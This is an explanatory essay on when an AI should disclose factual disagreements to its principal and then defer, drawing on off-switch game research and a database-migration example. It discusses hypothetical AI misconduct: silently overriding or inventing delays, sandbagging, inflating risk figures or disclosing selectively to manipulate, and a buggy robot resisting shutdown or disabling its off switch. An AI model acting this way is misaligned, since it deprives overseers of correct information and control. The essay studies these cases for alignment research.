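# Disclosing an AI's contrary beliefs and letting the human decide

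## An AI that thinks its principal is mistaken, and three ways it can respond

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts on someone's behalf will sometimes disagree with that person about a fact. A coding agent may expect the change its user requested to break the program, or a system that reads scans may be less sure of a diagnosis than the doctor is. The AI's *principal* is the person or organization it acts for and takes instructions from. The AI holds a *contrary belief* when the probability it gives to a factual claim differs from the principal's by enough to change which action looks best. Under one rule for such cases, *inform-then-defer*, the AI tells the principal its contrary belief and the reasons for it, then acts on whatever the principal decides.

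Two large AI companies already want their models to do roughly this. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes the values Anthropic intends for its model Claude, considers a user who wants a bug fixed by a method Claude thinks is wrong. It says Claude can voice its concerns but should then attempt the fix the user's way. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, puts faithfulness to human intent first among five values for its models. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the company's position as saying that the AI should warn a human who is about to do something foolish, and then let her do it.

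Most people would expect the same of a good employee. Whether the rule leads to better decisions than the alternatives depends on details that a small example can show.

### One migration, two probabilities

A manager has told an AI agent to move her company's customer records to a new database tonight. She values a successful migration at +10, a migration that corrupts the data at −30, and postponing at 0. She puts the chance of corruption at 5% because one of her team's roughly twenty similar migrations went wrong. The AI puts it at 40% because it compared the two databases and found date fields that the conversion script may misread.

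Write p for the probability of corruption. Going ahead is then worth

10(1 − p) − 30p = 10 − 40p,

which comes to 8 at the manager's 5% and to −6 at the AI's 40%. The expression reaches zero at p = 25%. This is the *break-even probability*, at which going ahead and holding back are equally good. The manager's figure lies below it and the AI's above it, so by her beliefs the migration should run tonight and by the AI's it should not. Had the AI arrived at 20%, it would have thought corruption four times as likely as she does, and the migration would still have looked worth running (at a value of 2). That would be a difference of opinion, but not a contrary belief.

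In this example, either the AI or the manager could be right. The AI has examined the date fields and the manager has not, but she may know that a colleague repaired the script this afternoon.

### Facts and goals

The manager and the AI agree about what matters here. Both count corrupted records as a loss of 30 and a finished migration as a gain of 10, and they differ only over how likely each outcome is. Decision theory has a standard way of keeping these two ingredients apart, which Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, take from the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage proved that, under certain conditions, a person's choices reveal a value for each act x of the form

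V(x) = Σ p(s) · u(x(s)).

The sum runs over the states of the world s. The probabilities p(s) are the person's beliefs about which state is actual, and u gives her "taste" for the outcome the act would produce in that state. An AI can share its principal's u completely and still choose differently because its p is different. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that this gap undermines the guarantees of both their own model and the earlier off-switch game, and they leave fixing it to future work. In the off-switch game, an AI chooses between acting, shutting down and waiting for a human who may stop it.

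A conflict of values can look the same from outside as a conflict of beliefs. Suppose the AI accepted the manager's 5% but counted corrupted data as a loss of 300. It would then value going ahead at 9.5 − 15 = −5.5, and would oppose the migration about as firmly as in the original case. Showing the manager the date fields would not help, because the two already agree on the odds. They would have to settle whose estimate of the damage counts, and no evidence about the script bears on that. Inform-then-defer is a remedy for conflicts of belief. When it works, it does so because the AI and its principal want the same thing, so a fact that changed the AI's mind is also a reason for the principal to reconsider. From here on, therefore, the manager's payoffs stay fixed and only the probability is in dispute.

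The AI can also have trouble telling the two conflicts apart. If it only sees the manager order the migration, it cannot know that she puts the chance of corruption at 5%. She might put it at 40% but count corruption as a loss of only 10. Going ahead would then be worth 6 − 4 = 2 to her, and she would give the same order knowing the risk. Benavoli and colleagues recommend that an AI learn the combined value V from a person's choices without splitting it into beliefs and tastes. That has technical advantages, but an AI trained this way on the manager's choices would adopt her 5% along with her dislike of corrupted data, even if the 5% is a mistake.

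### Whose beliefs decide what she wants

In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling an AI aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. *Truthful AI* (2021) adopts much the same notion under the name "intent alignment". The definition concerns the AI's motives and doesn't specify what the AI should do. It also leaves competence aside, so an AI that misreads an instruction or overlooks a side effect may still be aligned if it was trying to do what the operator wanted.

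The manager wants the migration to run tonight, and she wants her records intact. She sees no real conflict between the two at her 5% estimate of the risk, but at the AI's estimate of 40% the conflict is serious, and "what she wants" then has at least two readings. An AI that runs the migration is trying to do what she wants as she sees things, while one that cancels it is trying to do what she would want if she shared its estimate. Both satisfy Christiano's definition. This hardly refutes the definition, since Christiano himself called it imprecise and thought "what the operator wants" was even harder to pin down than "trying". But a designer who has built an aligned AI in this sense still has to decide what it does when the operator is misinformed. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) draws a related distinction between an agent that does what its user intends and one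 that does what is good for her.

One response is to plan for the goal behind the instruction. *Goal Alignment* (2023) treats the gap between a human's beliefs and the AI's model of the world as a neglected part of the alignment problem. Its algorithm asks the human questions until it can find a plan guaranteed to satisfy her true goal. It uses a model of her beliefs to choose the questions, which reduced the number it needed in the paper's first tests. In the manager's case, such a system would establish that she wants intact records in the new database, then plan for that using its own estimate of the risk. However, this approach assumes that the AI's model is the true one. If the script was repaired this afternoon, the AI would be planning around a danger that no longer exists.

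Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, has suggested that an AI should learn its user's prior as well as her values. A prior is the set of probabilities a person starts with before seeing the evidence. Demski argues that if an AI understands a user's values perfectly but holds beliefs she has no reason to trust, she has no reason to trust its plans either. The AI loses nothing by starting from her prior, because if the evidence would lead her to accept its model of the world, reasoning from her prior will lead the AI to accept that model too. He means the prior that people would endorse on reflection, which may differ a good deal from the beliefs an observer could infer from their behaviour.

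The migration case illustrates the suggestion. The manager's 5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 19, and the break-even probability of 25% to odds of 1 to 3. To move her past break-even, the evidence of the date fields must be more than 19/3, or about 6.3, times as likely to appear before a migration that will corrupt the data as before one that will not. If the AI also began at 5% and the date fields alone took it to 40% (odds of 2 to 3), it must have put that ratio at about 12.7. So the manager will postpone if she puts the ratio at more than half the AI's figure, even if she doesn't reach the AI's 40%.

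An AI that knew her prior well could work out for itself whether she would. Most AIs will not know it well, and they can find out more easily by showing her the date fields.

### Silence, override, disclosure

The first response is to obey in silence. The AI runs the migration without telling the manager its 40% figure. She keeps her authority, but she decides without a fact she would have wanted, and by the AI's estimate she loses 6.

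The AI can also override the manager silently, by leaving the migration undone or inventing a technical delay. This is *unilateral action*, in which the AI acts, or refuses to stop, on its own belief without the principal's decision. The best defence of it is that she would agree if she knew about the problem. OpenAI rejects this defence in the Model Spec passage that Mowshowitz quotes. The passage allows the model to raise consequences that the user has overlooked, but not to treat a prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. Silence also fails in practice, because a manager who never hears about the date fields will order the same migration tomorrow, with the same script.

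The third response is for the AI to tell her it thinks she is mistaken and then do as she decides. The table shows the value of each response depending on whether her probability or the AI's is correct.

| Response | If 5% is right | If 40% is right |
|---|---|---|
| Obey in silence | +8 | −6 |
| Override in silence | 0 | 0 |
| Inform, then defer | +8 if she goes ahead, 0 if she postpones | −6 if she goes ahead, 0 if she postpones |

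The best result is +8 in the left column and 0 in the right. Both are possible only in the last row, and neither is guaranteed there. The manager may postpone a sound migration because the AI alarmed her, which is *overreliance*, the acceptance of AI advice that is wrong. Or she may dismiss a correct warning, which is *underreliance*.

Whether disclosure is worthwhile depends on how often the manager makes each mistake. Let r be the probability that the AI's figure is right, s the probability that she postpones when it is right, and f the probability that she postpones when it is wrong. On average, informing and deferring then beats silent obedience by 6rs − 8(1 − r)f, and beats silent override by 8(1 − r)(1 − f) − 6r(1 − s). If a designer thinks the AI and the manager are equally likely to be right, r is one half. If the manager then postpones 70% of the time when the AI is right and 30%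 of the time when it is wrong, informing and deferring is worth 1.9 on average, compared with 1 for obedience and 0 for override. If she postpones half the time whether or not the AI is right, informing and deferring is worth only 0.5, which is less than silent obedience.

Whenever s and f are equal, the warning changes what the manager does without making her any more likely to be right. The payoff from inform-then-defer is then a weighted average of the payoffs from obeying and overriding, so it can never beat the better of the two. The rule can lead to better decisions than both only if s is larger than f, and here, at even odds, s must be larger by more than a third for disclosure to beat obedience. These payoffs don't include the rule's other merits, such as leaving the manager in charge of her own database.

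### The rule as a procedure

For someone who has to build or judge such a system, inform-then-defer comes down to four steps.

1. **Detect the conflict.** The AI compares its probability with the principal's, or with its best guess at hers, and checks whether the two fall on opposite sides of the break-even probability.
2. **Disclose.** It gives the manager its figure of 40% and the grounds for it, here the date fields and the lines of the script that may misread them.
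3. **Wait.** It does not start the migration. Nor does it stall until tonight's window has closed, since that would amount to postponing the job on its own authority.
4. **Act on the decision.** If she still says go, it runs the migration as carefully as it would have done had it agreed with her. Askell and Carlsmith rule out the tempting alternative, which they call sandbagging: doing a job worse than one could while implying that this is one's best.

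The procedure requires an honest AI but cannot make the AI honest, and good intentions do not ensure honesty either. *Truthful AI* points out that a system can have either alignment or truthfulness without the other. An AI that wanted the manager's records to survive might report 80% instead of 40%, because the higher number is more likely to stop her. By its own beliefs it would be saving her 6, but she would no longer be deciding on the facts as the AI sees them.

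The manager must also be able to evaluate what the AI tells her. Here, she can open the script and look at how it handles dates. If the 40% came instead from a pattern across thousands of past migrations that nobody could inspect, she would have little evidence besides the number and the AI's record, and s might not be much larger than f.

Letting the human decide also requires enough time for them to answer. A migration planned for tonight can wait an hour, but *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* notes that AI systems working at superhuman speed may leave no room for immediate and continuous human direction.

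Finally, the AI must not use disclosure to steer the decision. It can get the decision it prefers without saying anything false, by describing the date fields at length and leaving out three clean rehearsals. At some point, such *selective disclosure* becomes manipulation. Plain disclosure may work even in imperfect conditions. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026), which studies algorithms that point a human to certain features of a case, suggests that revealing real features may still lead to reasonable decisions when the two sides differ in beliefs, partly differ in preferences and do not fully trust each other. But the paper offers this as a direction for extending its model, whose main version assumes that both sides want the same thing.

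## When full disclosure makes deferring the best policy

A warning helps the manager only if she heeds it more often when it is right than when it is wrong. If the AI can tell her everything it has seen, and she makes the best possible use of everything she hears, then no policy does better, on average, than telling her and letting her decide. The proof comes from work on the off-switch game, a small model, and relies on several assumptions that real cases may not meet.

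### Why an unsure AI waits

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when an AI would have a reason to let people switch it off. Their worry was that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to stay on, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Their game has a human, a robot, and one possible action worth some amount U to the human. The robot moves first and has three options:

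- It can act at once, bypassing the human, for a payoff of U.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it (payoff U) or switches the robot off (payoff 0).

Both players receive the same payoff, so the robot wants whatever is good for the human. But it doesn't know U, because U depends on her preferences and she cannot write those down in full. She does know U, and if she is rational she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of U with every loss replaced by zero, and

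E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The right-hand side is the value of the better option between acting at once and switching off. If the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, the inequality is strict and the robot does best to let the human decide.

The migration fits this form if the AI doesn't know how much the manager minds corrupted data. Suppose both put the chance of corruption at 40%, and the AI thinks she is equally likely to count corruption as a loss of 30 or of 10. The migration is worth −6 to her if she would lose 30 and 2 if she would lose 10. Running it unasked is worth −2 on average, and cancelling it is worth 0. Waiting for her decision is worth 1 on average, because she will approve the migration only if it is worth 2 to her.

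All of this depends on her answer tracking U. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would give some average of U and 0, which can never exceed the larger of the two. An AI that is already certain of U also has nothing to learn from her, and it does worse by asking if she sometimes errs. A designer might try to make the AI defer by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the AI was most valuable to its user when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that adding more uncertainty made it more deferential but less useful.

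The example also assumed that the manager agreed with the 40% estimate. If she keeps her own estimate of 5%, going ahead looks worth 8 to her if she would lose 30 and 9 if she would lose 10. She says yes either way, so the AI learns nothing about her preferences from her permission. By the AI's own estimate, waiting is now worth −2, the same as going ahead without asking, and it would do better to cancel. The original game leaves this case out because its human already knows what the action is worth. In a footnote, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that the two sides may have different information, but the danger they describe is an AI that lacks a fact the human has.

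### The File Deletion Game

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each player see only part of the situation. The three moves and the shared payoff are unchanged. Each player now needs a policy, a rule for what to do after each possible observation, and the aim is to find the pair of policies with the highest average payoff.

In their File Deletion Game, a human wants to delete some files with an AI's help. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has a piece of code that works either on the old version ("legacy") or on the new one ("modern"), and only the AI knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

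| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the old system, which accounts for the −5. Legacy code on the new system merely fails to delete the files.

Suppose the AI always waits for the human to decide, and the two cannot talk. A human on version 1.0 faces an even chance of +3 or −5, an average of −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0 she faces an even chance of −1 or +5, an average of 2, so she agrees. The code runs only in the two bottom cells, which gives the human and the AI an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

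The AI can improve on this by running legacy code without asking and waiting only when the code is modern. The human still refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0. The players now also gain the +3 from running legacy code on 1.0, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues prove that no pair of policies does better without communication. So the AI should act without asking the human half the time, even though both players are rational and want the same thing.

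If the AI tells the human which code it has, the human runs legacy code on 1.0 and modern code on 2.0 and refuses the two mismatches, so the average is (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

| Arrangement | 1.0, legacy (+3) | 1.0, modern (−5) | 2.0, legacy (−1) | 2.0, modern (+5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait, say nothing | – | – | runs | runs | 1 |
| Act alone on legacy, wait on modern | runs | – | runs | runs | 7/4 |
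| Report the code, let her decide | runs | – | – | runs | 2 |

Even someone who saw both facts could earn at most 2. Acting alone earned 3/4 more than waiting silently, but 1/4 less than waiting when the AI said a single word.

### Who can safely decide

The general result depends on whether one side's observation is *redundant*. The AI's observation is redundant if, once we know what the human has seen, learning what the AI has seen would tell us nothing more about the state of the world. Formally, the AI's observation is independent of the state given the human's. Garber and colleagues prove that in this case some best pair of policies has the AI always waiting. This holds even if neither player knows the whole truth, as long as the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows.

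If the AI had an exact copy of the human's observation, it would know nothing she doesn't. She could then make any decision it would have made, so it would lose nothing by always waiting. If the AI has only its own, less informative observation, the same policies still work and earn the same payoff, because the AI was waiting whatever it saw. Losing information cannot raise the best achievable payoff, so policies that were best before are still best.

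If the AI has at least as many possible messages as possible observations, it can use a different message for each observation. It can then share everything it observed and always defer without loss. This is the formal case for inform-then-defer. The claim is only that "some best pair" of policies has the AI always defer, so other policies might earn just as much.

The migration shows what deferring adds to disclosure. Suppose the AI's 40% estimate of the risk of corruption already allows for a one-in-three chance that a colleague repaired the script this afternoon. A repaired script is safe, and an unrepaired one corrupts the data 60% of the time. The manager knows whether the script was repaired, but she has no reason to connect that with tonight's risk until the AI tells her about the date fields. She then goes ahead if it was repaired, for +10, and postpones if it wasn't, since going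 ahead would be worth 10 − 40 × 0.6 = −14. By the AI's own estimate, disclosing and deferring is worth 10/3 on average, or about 3.3, against −6 for obeying in silence and 0 for cancelling in silence. The AI should therefore want her to decide, even though everything it knows favors cancelling over going ahead.

Her part is easier if the AI reports the date fields and the script version it examined as well as the 40% figure. From the number alone, she can't tell whether the AI has already accounted for the repair. In the model, the AI makes deferring safe by sharing the observation itself, since a conclusion drawn from it may leave out the information she needs.

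Full disclosure also spares the human and the AI a hard coordination problem. Garber and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies when the players cannot talk freely is NP-complete in general, which means that no fast general method is known. With a full report, the human only has to choose the better of two options.

### How a little more information can reduce deference

Garber and colleagues prove that more information or more messages never lower the best average payoff, but they can make the AI defer either more or less. A designer therefore can't assume that partial disclosure will make the AI more willing to wait.

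They show this for information with a variant of the file game, which now has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely kinds of code. Again, only the AI sees the code.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version, she can't tell 1.0 from 1.1. Running unknown code on a version that starts with 1 is worth (1 − 5 − 2 + 3)/4 = −3/4 on average, so she refuses, and she agrees only on 2.0. The AI can't improve on this by acting alone, so it always waits, and the pair's average payoff is 1.

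Then she learns to read the whole version number. She still refuses on 1.0 because she might get the −5, but she now agrees on 1.1. If the AI always waited for her, the pair would average 7/6. They average 4/3 if the AI runs code A without asking and waits only with code B, so the best policy has the AI consult her less now that she is better informed.

The extra payoff comes from the +1 in the top row. The human has to forgo it when she decides on 1.0, because she can't distinguish it from the −5 beside it. The AI gains the +1 by running code A itself, and the code now runs in every cell except the −5. No pair of policies could select exactly those five cells when she couldn't tell 1.0 from 1.1. Her new knowledge made a better plan possible, and that plan happened to involve less deferring to her. In another of the paper's examples, a bug-fixing assistant that can't tell "some" bugs from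 "many" consults its user less than one that can, so keeping an AI ignorant doesn't reliably make it defer.

Waiting is also a signal. If the human knows that the AI runs code A without asking, a request for approval tells her that it has code B. An AI that can't communicate any other way can send only one bit, by waiting or not waiting, and the best use of that bit depends on what she already knows. The reversal doesn't depend on her reading the signal, though, since Garber and colleagues get the same behaviour in this example with a human who ignores it.

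If the AI could name the code, it would need none of this. It would always wait, and the fully informed human would avoid the −2 as well as the −5, making the average 5/3. The value of a disclosure depends on what other information the human can combine it with. A human who saw only the first digit would gain nothing from hearing the code's name, because she would refuse either code on 1.0 or 1.1.

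Limited communication produces the same reversal. The example below is a rescaled and slightly altered version of one by Garber and colleagues. The AI sees X, Y or Z, the human sees 1, 2, 3 or 4, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the AI can't say anything, it should always wait. The human allows the action only when she sees 4, and the cells where it goes ahead add up to 30. With two words, the AI should use one for X and the other for Y, and act alone on Z, for a total of 39.5. If it always waited, two of its three observations would have to share a word, and the best total would be 39. With three words it can name everything it sees, and always waiting is best again, with a total of 41.5. As the channel widens, deference therefore goes from complete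 to partial and back to complete. (The table has 1.5 where Garber and colleagues have the equivalent of 1, because their value leaves the two-word policies tied at 39.) Making X and Y rarer, and raising the stakes on them to match, can make the share of cases in which the two-word AI waits arbitrarily small.

A status light that shows red, amber or green is a channel of this sort, because it gives a migration agent only three signals for everything it might find in a database. The guarantee that deferring is the best policy covers an AI that can pass on its whole observation. A designer who adds the light to a silent system can't predict how much closer, if at all, it brings the system to that guarantee.

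### What the guarantee takes for granted

The guarantee depends heavily on the human and the AI sharing one payoff. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) studied similar robots, which learn what a human values from her behaviour, and gave one of them a bug. With probability 10%, its reward function has a plus sign in place of a minus. In half of those cases, the robot expects a large gain from an action that actually loses 50. When the human orders it to shut down, it carries on because it wrongly calculates that stopping would be a waste. These cases arise 5% of the time and lower the game's average value by 2.5. Since the payoff can never exceed 2, it would be better not to play. Hard-wiring the robot to obey the shutdown order brought the value back up to 0.9, but only until Carey gave it a way around the button. He objects that the theorem covers cases where the AI's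 objective is right, while an off switch is meant for when everything else has gone wrong.

The same bug would undermine disclosure. Communication works in the file game because the AI gains nothing by misreporting the code, but an AI with a different payoff might gain a lot. Even a payoff that both sides pursue may leave out something the human cares about. Garber and colleagues point out that bypassing her could then be optimal in the model but still worrying.

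The human also has to be rational. If the manager in the earlier example, where both accept the 40%, gives the wrong answer a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 1 − 4e, and the AI should cancel without asking once she errs more than a quarter of the time. That treats all errors as equally likely, which is harsh. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and let the human allow an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a more erratic human. With β = 2, she would wrongly stop the migration worth 2 about 27% of the time but wrongly allow the one worth −6 only 5% of the time, and waiting would still be worth about 0.6. For an AI whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that waiting beats the next best option by

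Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how much more readily she allows an action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the AI's best guess. The AI has more reason to wait when it is uncertain and she is responsive to the action's value, and less reason when it has a strong opinion. Their limiting case is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's judgment about what to do is quite reliable and the toddler's isn't, so it wouldn't make sense to give the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the analysis beyond this one model of human error.

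A person can also reason well about the odds and still not understand why an AI is asking for approval. In Tong (2026), *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, a warehouse robot's sensors show that a shelf bracket will give way if it makes the fast grab it is planning. The operator gains 430 from a safe grab and loses 840 from a hazardous one. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so the grab looks worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and she would approve it. The robot can foresee her approval, and asking would reduce the payoff by 100, so it doesn't ask, and the load falls. If she had understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would have stopped it. Tong tells the same story about a coding agent that finds a hidden bug and a chief executive who can't read code. The robot in this model can only proceed or ask, and one that could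 also abandon the plan on its own would do less damage. Still, the case shows that asking permission is different from disclosing a belief, because the robot could ask "Shall I go ahead?" without telling the operator that the bracket will give way.

Giving a person like this operator only part of the information can lower the shared payoff. Garber and colleagues give an example in which a human who infers nothing from the AI's waiting averages 1/2 with a blurred view of the situation and 1/3 with a sharper one. The sharper view leads her to refuse an action that the AI would have screened for her. An AI that cared only about the shared payoff would therefore have a reason to keep her view blurred.

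The basic game has a single round, and the AI loses nothing by asking for feedback. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) found that minor changes to either assumption, or to the human's rationality, can produce an AI that doesn't defer. For instance, an AI that loses some reward each time it asks a question will sometimes not ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that in a longer game, the AI might disable the switch, get the information it needs another way, and only then decide whether the action was a good idea.

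Repetition can also help, because Tong's operator may ignore the robot's question today but notice that it asked and listen tomorrow. If future rounds count for 90% as much as the present one, always asking about hazards beats never asking, as long as the robot thinks there is at least a 13% chance that she is the sort of operator who would want to stop. Failing that, she can learn from the accidents, since nine in ten hazardous grabs end with something on the floor.

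The problem is more complicated when several AIs act at once, a case that *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond) begins to study. If each AI expects another to act first, every one of them stands to lose a lot by waiting for a human.

For contrary beliefs, the key assumption is that both players know the structure of the game, which means they agree on what each might observe and how likely each state was to begin with. Any remaining disagreement then comes from having seen different evidence, and disclosure removes it. But two people can also read the same evidence differently. If the manager thinks the date fields are less than half as strong a sign of trouble as the AI does, she will still say go after learning everything the AI knows, and the AI will still expect to lose 6 by deferring to her. Garber and colleagues leave the case of players with different priors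 to future work. Carey and Everitt (2023) also assume a lot of shared knowledge for a related result in *Human Control*. They prove that a value-learning AI will respect shutdown requests under several conditions, one of which is that the AI knows what the human has observed.

### The same result in reverse

The proof does not depend on which player is the human, so if the human's observation is redundant given the AI's, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the AI never waits. In the file game, she could tell the AI which version she runs, and it would run matching code and drop the rest. The average payoff is again 2. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, describes an off-switch game in which the human sends the AI examples of her choices, and the AI uses them to estimate what she values. She has no incentive to lie, and the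 AI has a reason to leave its off switch alone only while it is still uncertain about her utility.

So the model gives a reason to talk, but no reason to prefer either side as the decision-maker afterwards. It does matter who decides when only one side can share everything it knows, because the decision should then go to the other side. That often favours the human. She can easily pass on a version number, but the original game assumes that she can't write down her preferences in full, while an AI that has found a suspicious date field can point to it. The same reasoning favours the AI when its 40% comes from a pattern across thousands of past migrations that it can't convey to her.

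A designer who wants the human to decide even then needs a reason from outside the shared payoff, such as the chance that the AI's objective contains a mistake like Carey's. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes this approach in Garber and colleagues' game. It gives the AI a small set of additional utilities that guarantee deference in a single round, so deferring no longer has to maximize the shared payoff.

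## Deciding whether the human should keep the final say when the AI knows more

An AI that has told its principal everything it knows may still expect her to choose badly. In the off-switch results, deferring to her is the best policy only if she makes the best use of what the AI tells her, and people often don't. This is a serious argument for letting the AI overrule her.

### What obedience costs

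Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, modelled a person who gives a robot one order per round. She knows what she values but sometimes orders the wrong action. As in the off-switch game, she makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The robot estimates her values from the orders it has received so far, and it may ignore the latest one. Its *autonomy advantage* is how much more reward it earns, on average, than a robot that follows every order.

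A robot can gain this advantage only by sometimes disobeying, because when it obeys it does exactly as well as the obedient robot. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot acting on its average estimate of her values never does worse, on average, than the obedient one. The best robot obeys every order only if she is perfectly rational. After a hundred orders, it has learned enough about her tastes to recognize the next order as a mistake, and in the long run it follows her orders only when they are the best action. Its advantage is eventually larger with a more erratic person, but it learns more slowly because her orders are poorer evidence of what she values.

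These results assume that the robot has the right model of her. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots whose models included irrelevant features of an action or left out features she cared about, such as speed or cost. Robots with extra features obeyed more than they should have, but still reached the full advantage in the end. Robots with missing features obeyed too little, and some did worse than robots that always obeyed, because they treated sensible orders as errors. Suppose the manager has promised her auditors a working database by morning. An AI with no way to represent the auditors would see no sense in her order and might cancel a migration she had good reason to want.

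A robot can sometimes detect this problem. In one of the simulations, it obeyed the first ten orders and counted how many it would have followed if each had been the only order it had seen. Almost any single order is the best one for some set of values, so a robot that picks the values making the human's order most likely should nearly always agree with it. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. This check improved the results when features were missing and didn't worsen them when none were. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually judge for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

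A contrary belief creates a further difficulty because the manager's mistake is systematic. She orders one migration after another because she thinks each has a 5% risk. Suppose the AI wrongly assumes that she shares its 40% estimate. It would then infer from her order that 6 − 0.4L is positive, where L is the loss she attaches to corrupted data, and so that L is below 15. Her actual figure is 30. If the AI later had to decide on another migration with a 35% risk and nobody to ask, it would think going ahead was worth at least 6.5 − 0.35 × 15 = 1.25. By her values it is worth −4. If the AI had told her about its 40% estimate, her order would have been much better evidence of what she wants.

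If an AI's model of what people want is bad enough, more evidence may not correct it. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Stuart Russell, who founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, debated this in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Yudkowsky argued that an AI which learns people's preferences will stop asking once further answers would help too little to justify asking, and will then act on whatever it has learned. If it learned in a flawed way, it will resist correction, and it may start resisting before it stops asking because it can predict that it will stop. Russell replied that an AI could become certain of a very bad goal only if its designers had given the true goal zero probability at the start. He added that an AI whose goal was very slightly wrong would probably still serve people far better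 than their own efforts.

Astral Codex Ten says the crux is whether the AI can end up with a wrong model of what people want that can't be corrected. The simulations show on a small scale how this could happen, because a robot can't learn about a feature it cannot represent, however many orders it receives.

### When to hand over every decision

The manager can also consider the question from her own side. Before she knows what the AI will conclude, should she let it choose for her? Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, studied when a person should prefer an expert's probabilities to her own for making any decision at all. Their answer is a condition called *total trust*. If she learns that the expert expects some quantity to be at least t, she must expect it to be at least t as well:

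E_human[X | E_AI(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every threshold t.

Dorst and colleagues prove that, if the human and the AI share the same goals, she should be willing to hand over every decision if and only if she totally trusts the AI. A simple example shows why total trust is necessary. Suppose that if she learned the AI expects X to be at least 10, she would expect X to be only 8. Now suppose the AI must choose between X and a sure amount just below 10. It will take X whenever its estimate is 10 or more, and in those cases she expects to get 8 instead of almost 10. She would therefore rather take the sure amount herself than let the AI choose.

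*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-state example in which total trust holds. The world is in state *a* or state *b*, and the human thinks each equally likely. She also knows that the AI will assign the true state a probability of 80% if it is *a* and 90% if it is *b*. Someone offers two bets, one that pays 1 in *a* and loses 1 in *b*, and another that does the reverse.

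| | AI's estimate for first bet | AI's estimate for second bet | AI's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State a | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | −0.6 | first | 1 |
| State b | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 0.8 | second | 1 |

Choosing for herself is worth 0 to the human, and letting the AI choose is worth 1. The AI is never certain, but in both states its beliefs are closer to the truth than hers.

Dorst and colleagues describe the opposite case, an "anti-expert" that assigns 80% probability to whichever state is false. Letting it choose is worth −1, because it would pick the losing bet every time. It should never make the decision, but a human who knew it was an anti-expert would gain a great deal from hearing its opinion, because she could do the reverse.

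The same holds for an AI that is merely overconfident. A post about *local trust* on the forum LessWrong, based largely on the work of Dorst and colleagues, uses the example of a weather forecaster called Alice. Before hearing her forecast, a listener puts the chance of rain at 40%. If Alice says 75%, the listener moves to 70%. For any bet on rain, the listener would rather let Alice choose than act on the original 40%, but would do better still to hear her forecast and then decide. If the listener would adopt Alice's number, letting her choose is as good as hearing her forecast and then deciding.

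This is a strong argument for inform-then-defer from the principal's point of view, because she can still follow the AI's advice after hearing it. But it assumes that she will respond to the news as well as she expects to. If the manager would panic and postpone at the mention of any risk, she may do better to let the AI choose.

### Why one kind of decision needs less trust

Suppose that when the AI reports a 40% risk of corruption, the manager moves only to 30%. This violates total trust, but she and the AI would both still postpone tonight's migration, because 30% and 40% are both above the break-even point of 25%. For a less important database, where corruption means a loss of 20, the break-even probability is one third. The AI would cancel that migration, while she would give it an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1. She can sensibly let the AI decide about the first database and decide about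 the second herself.

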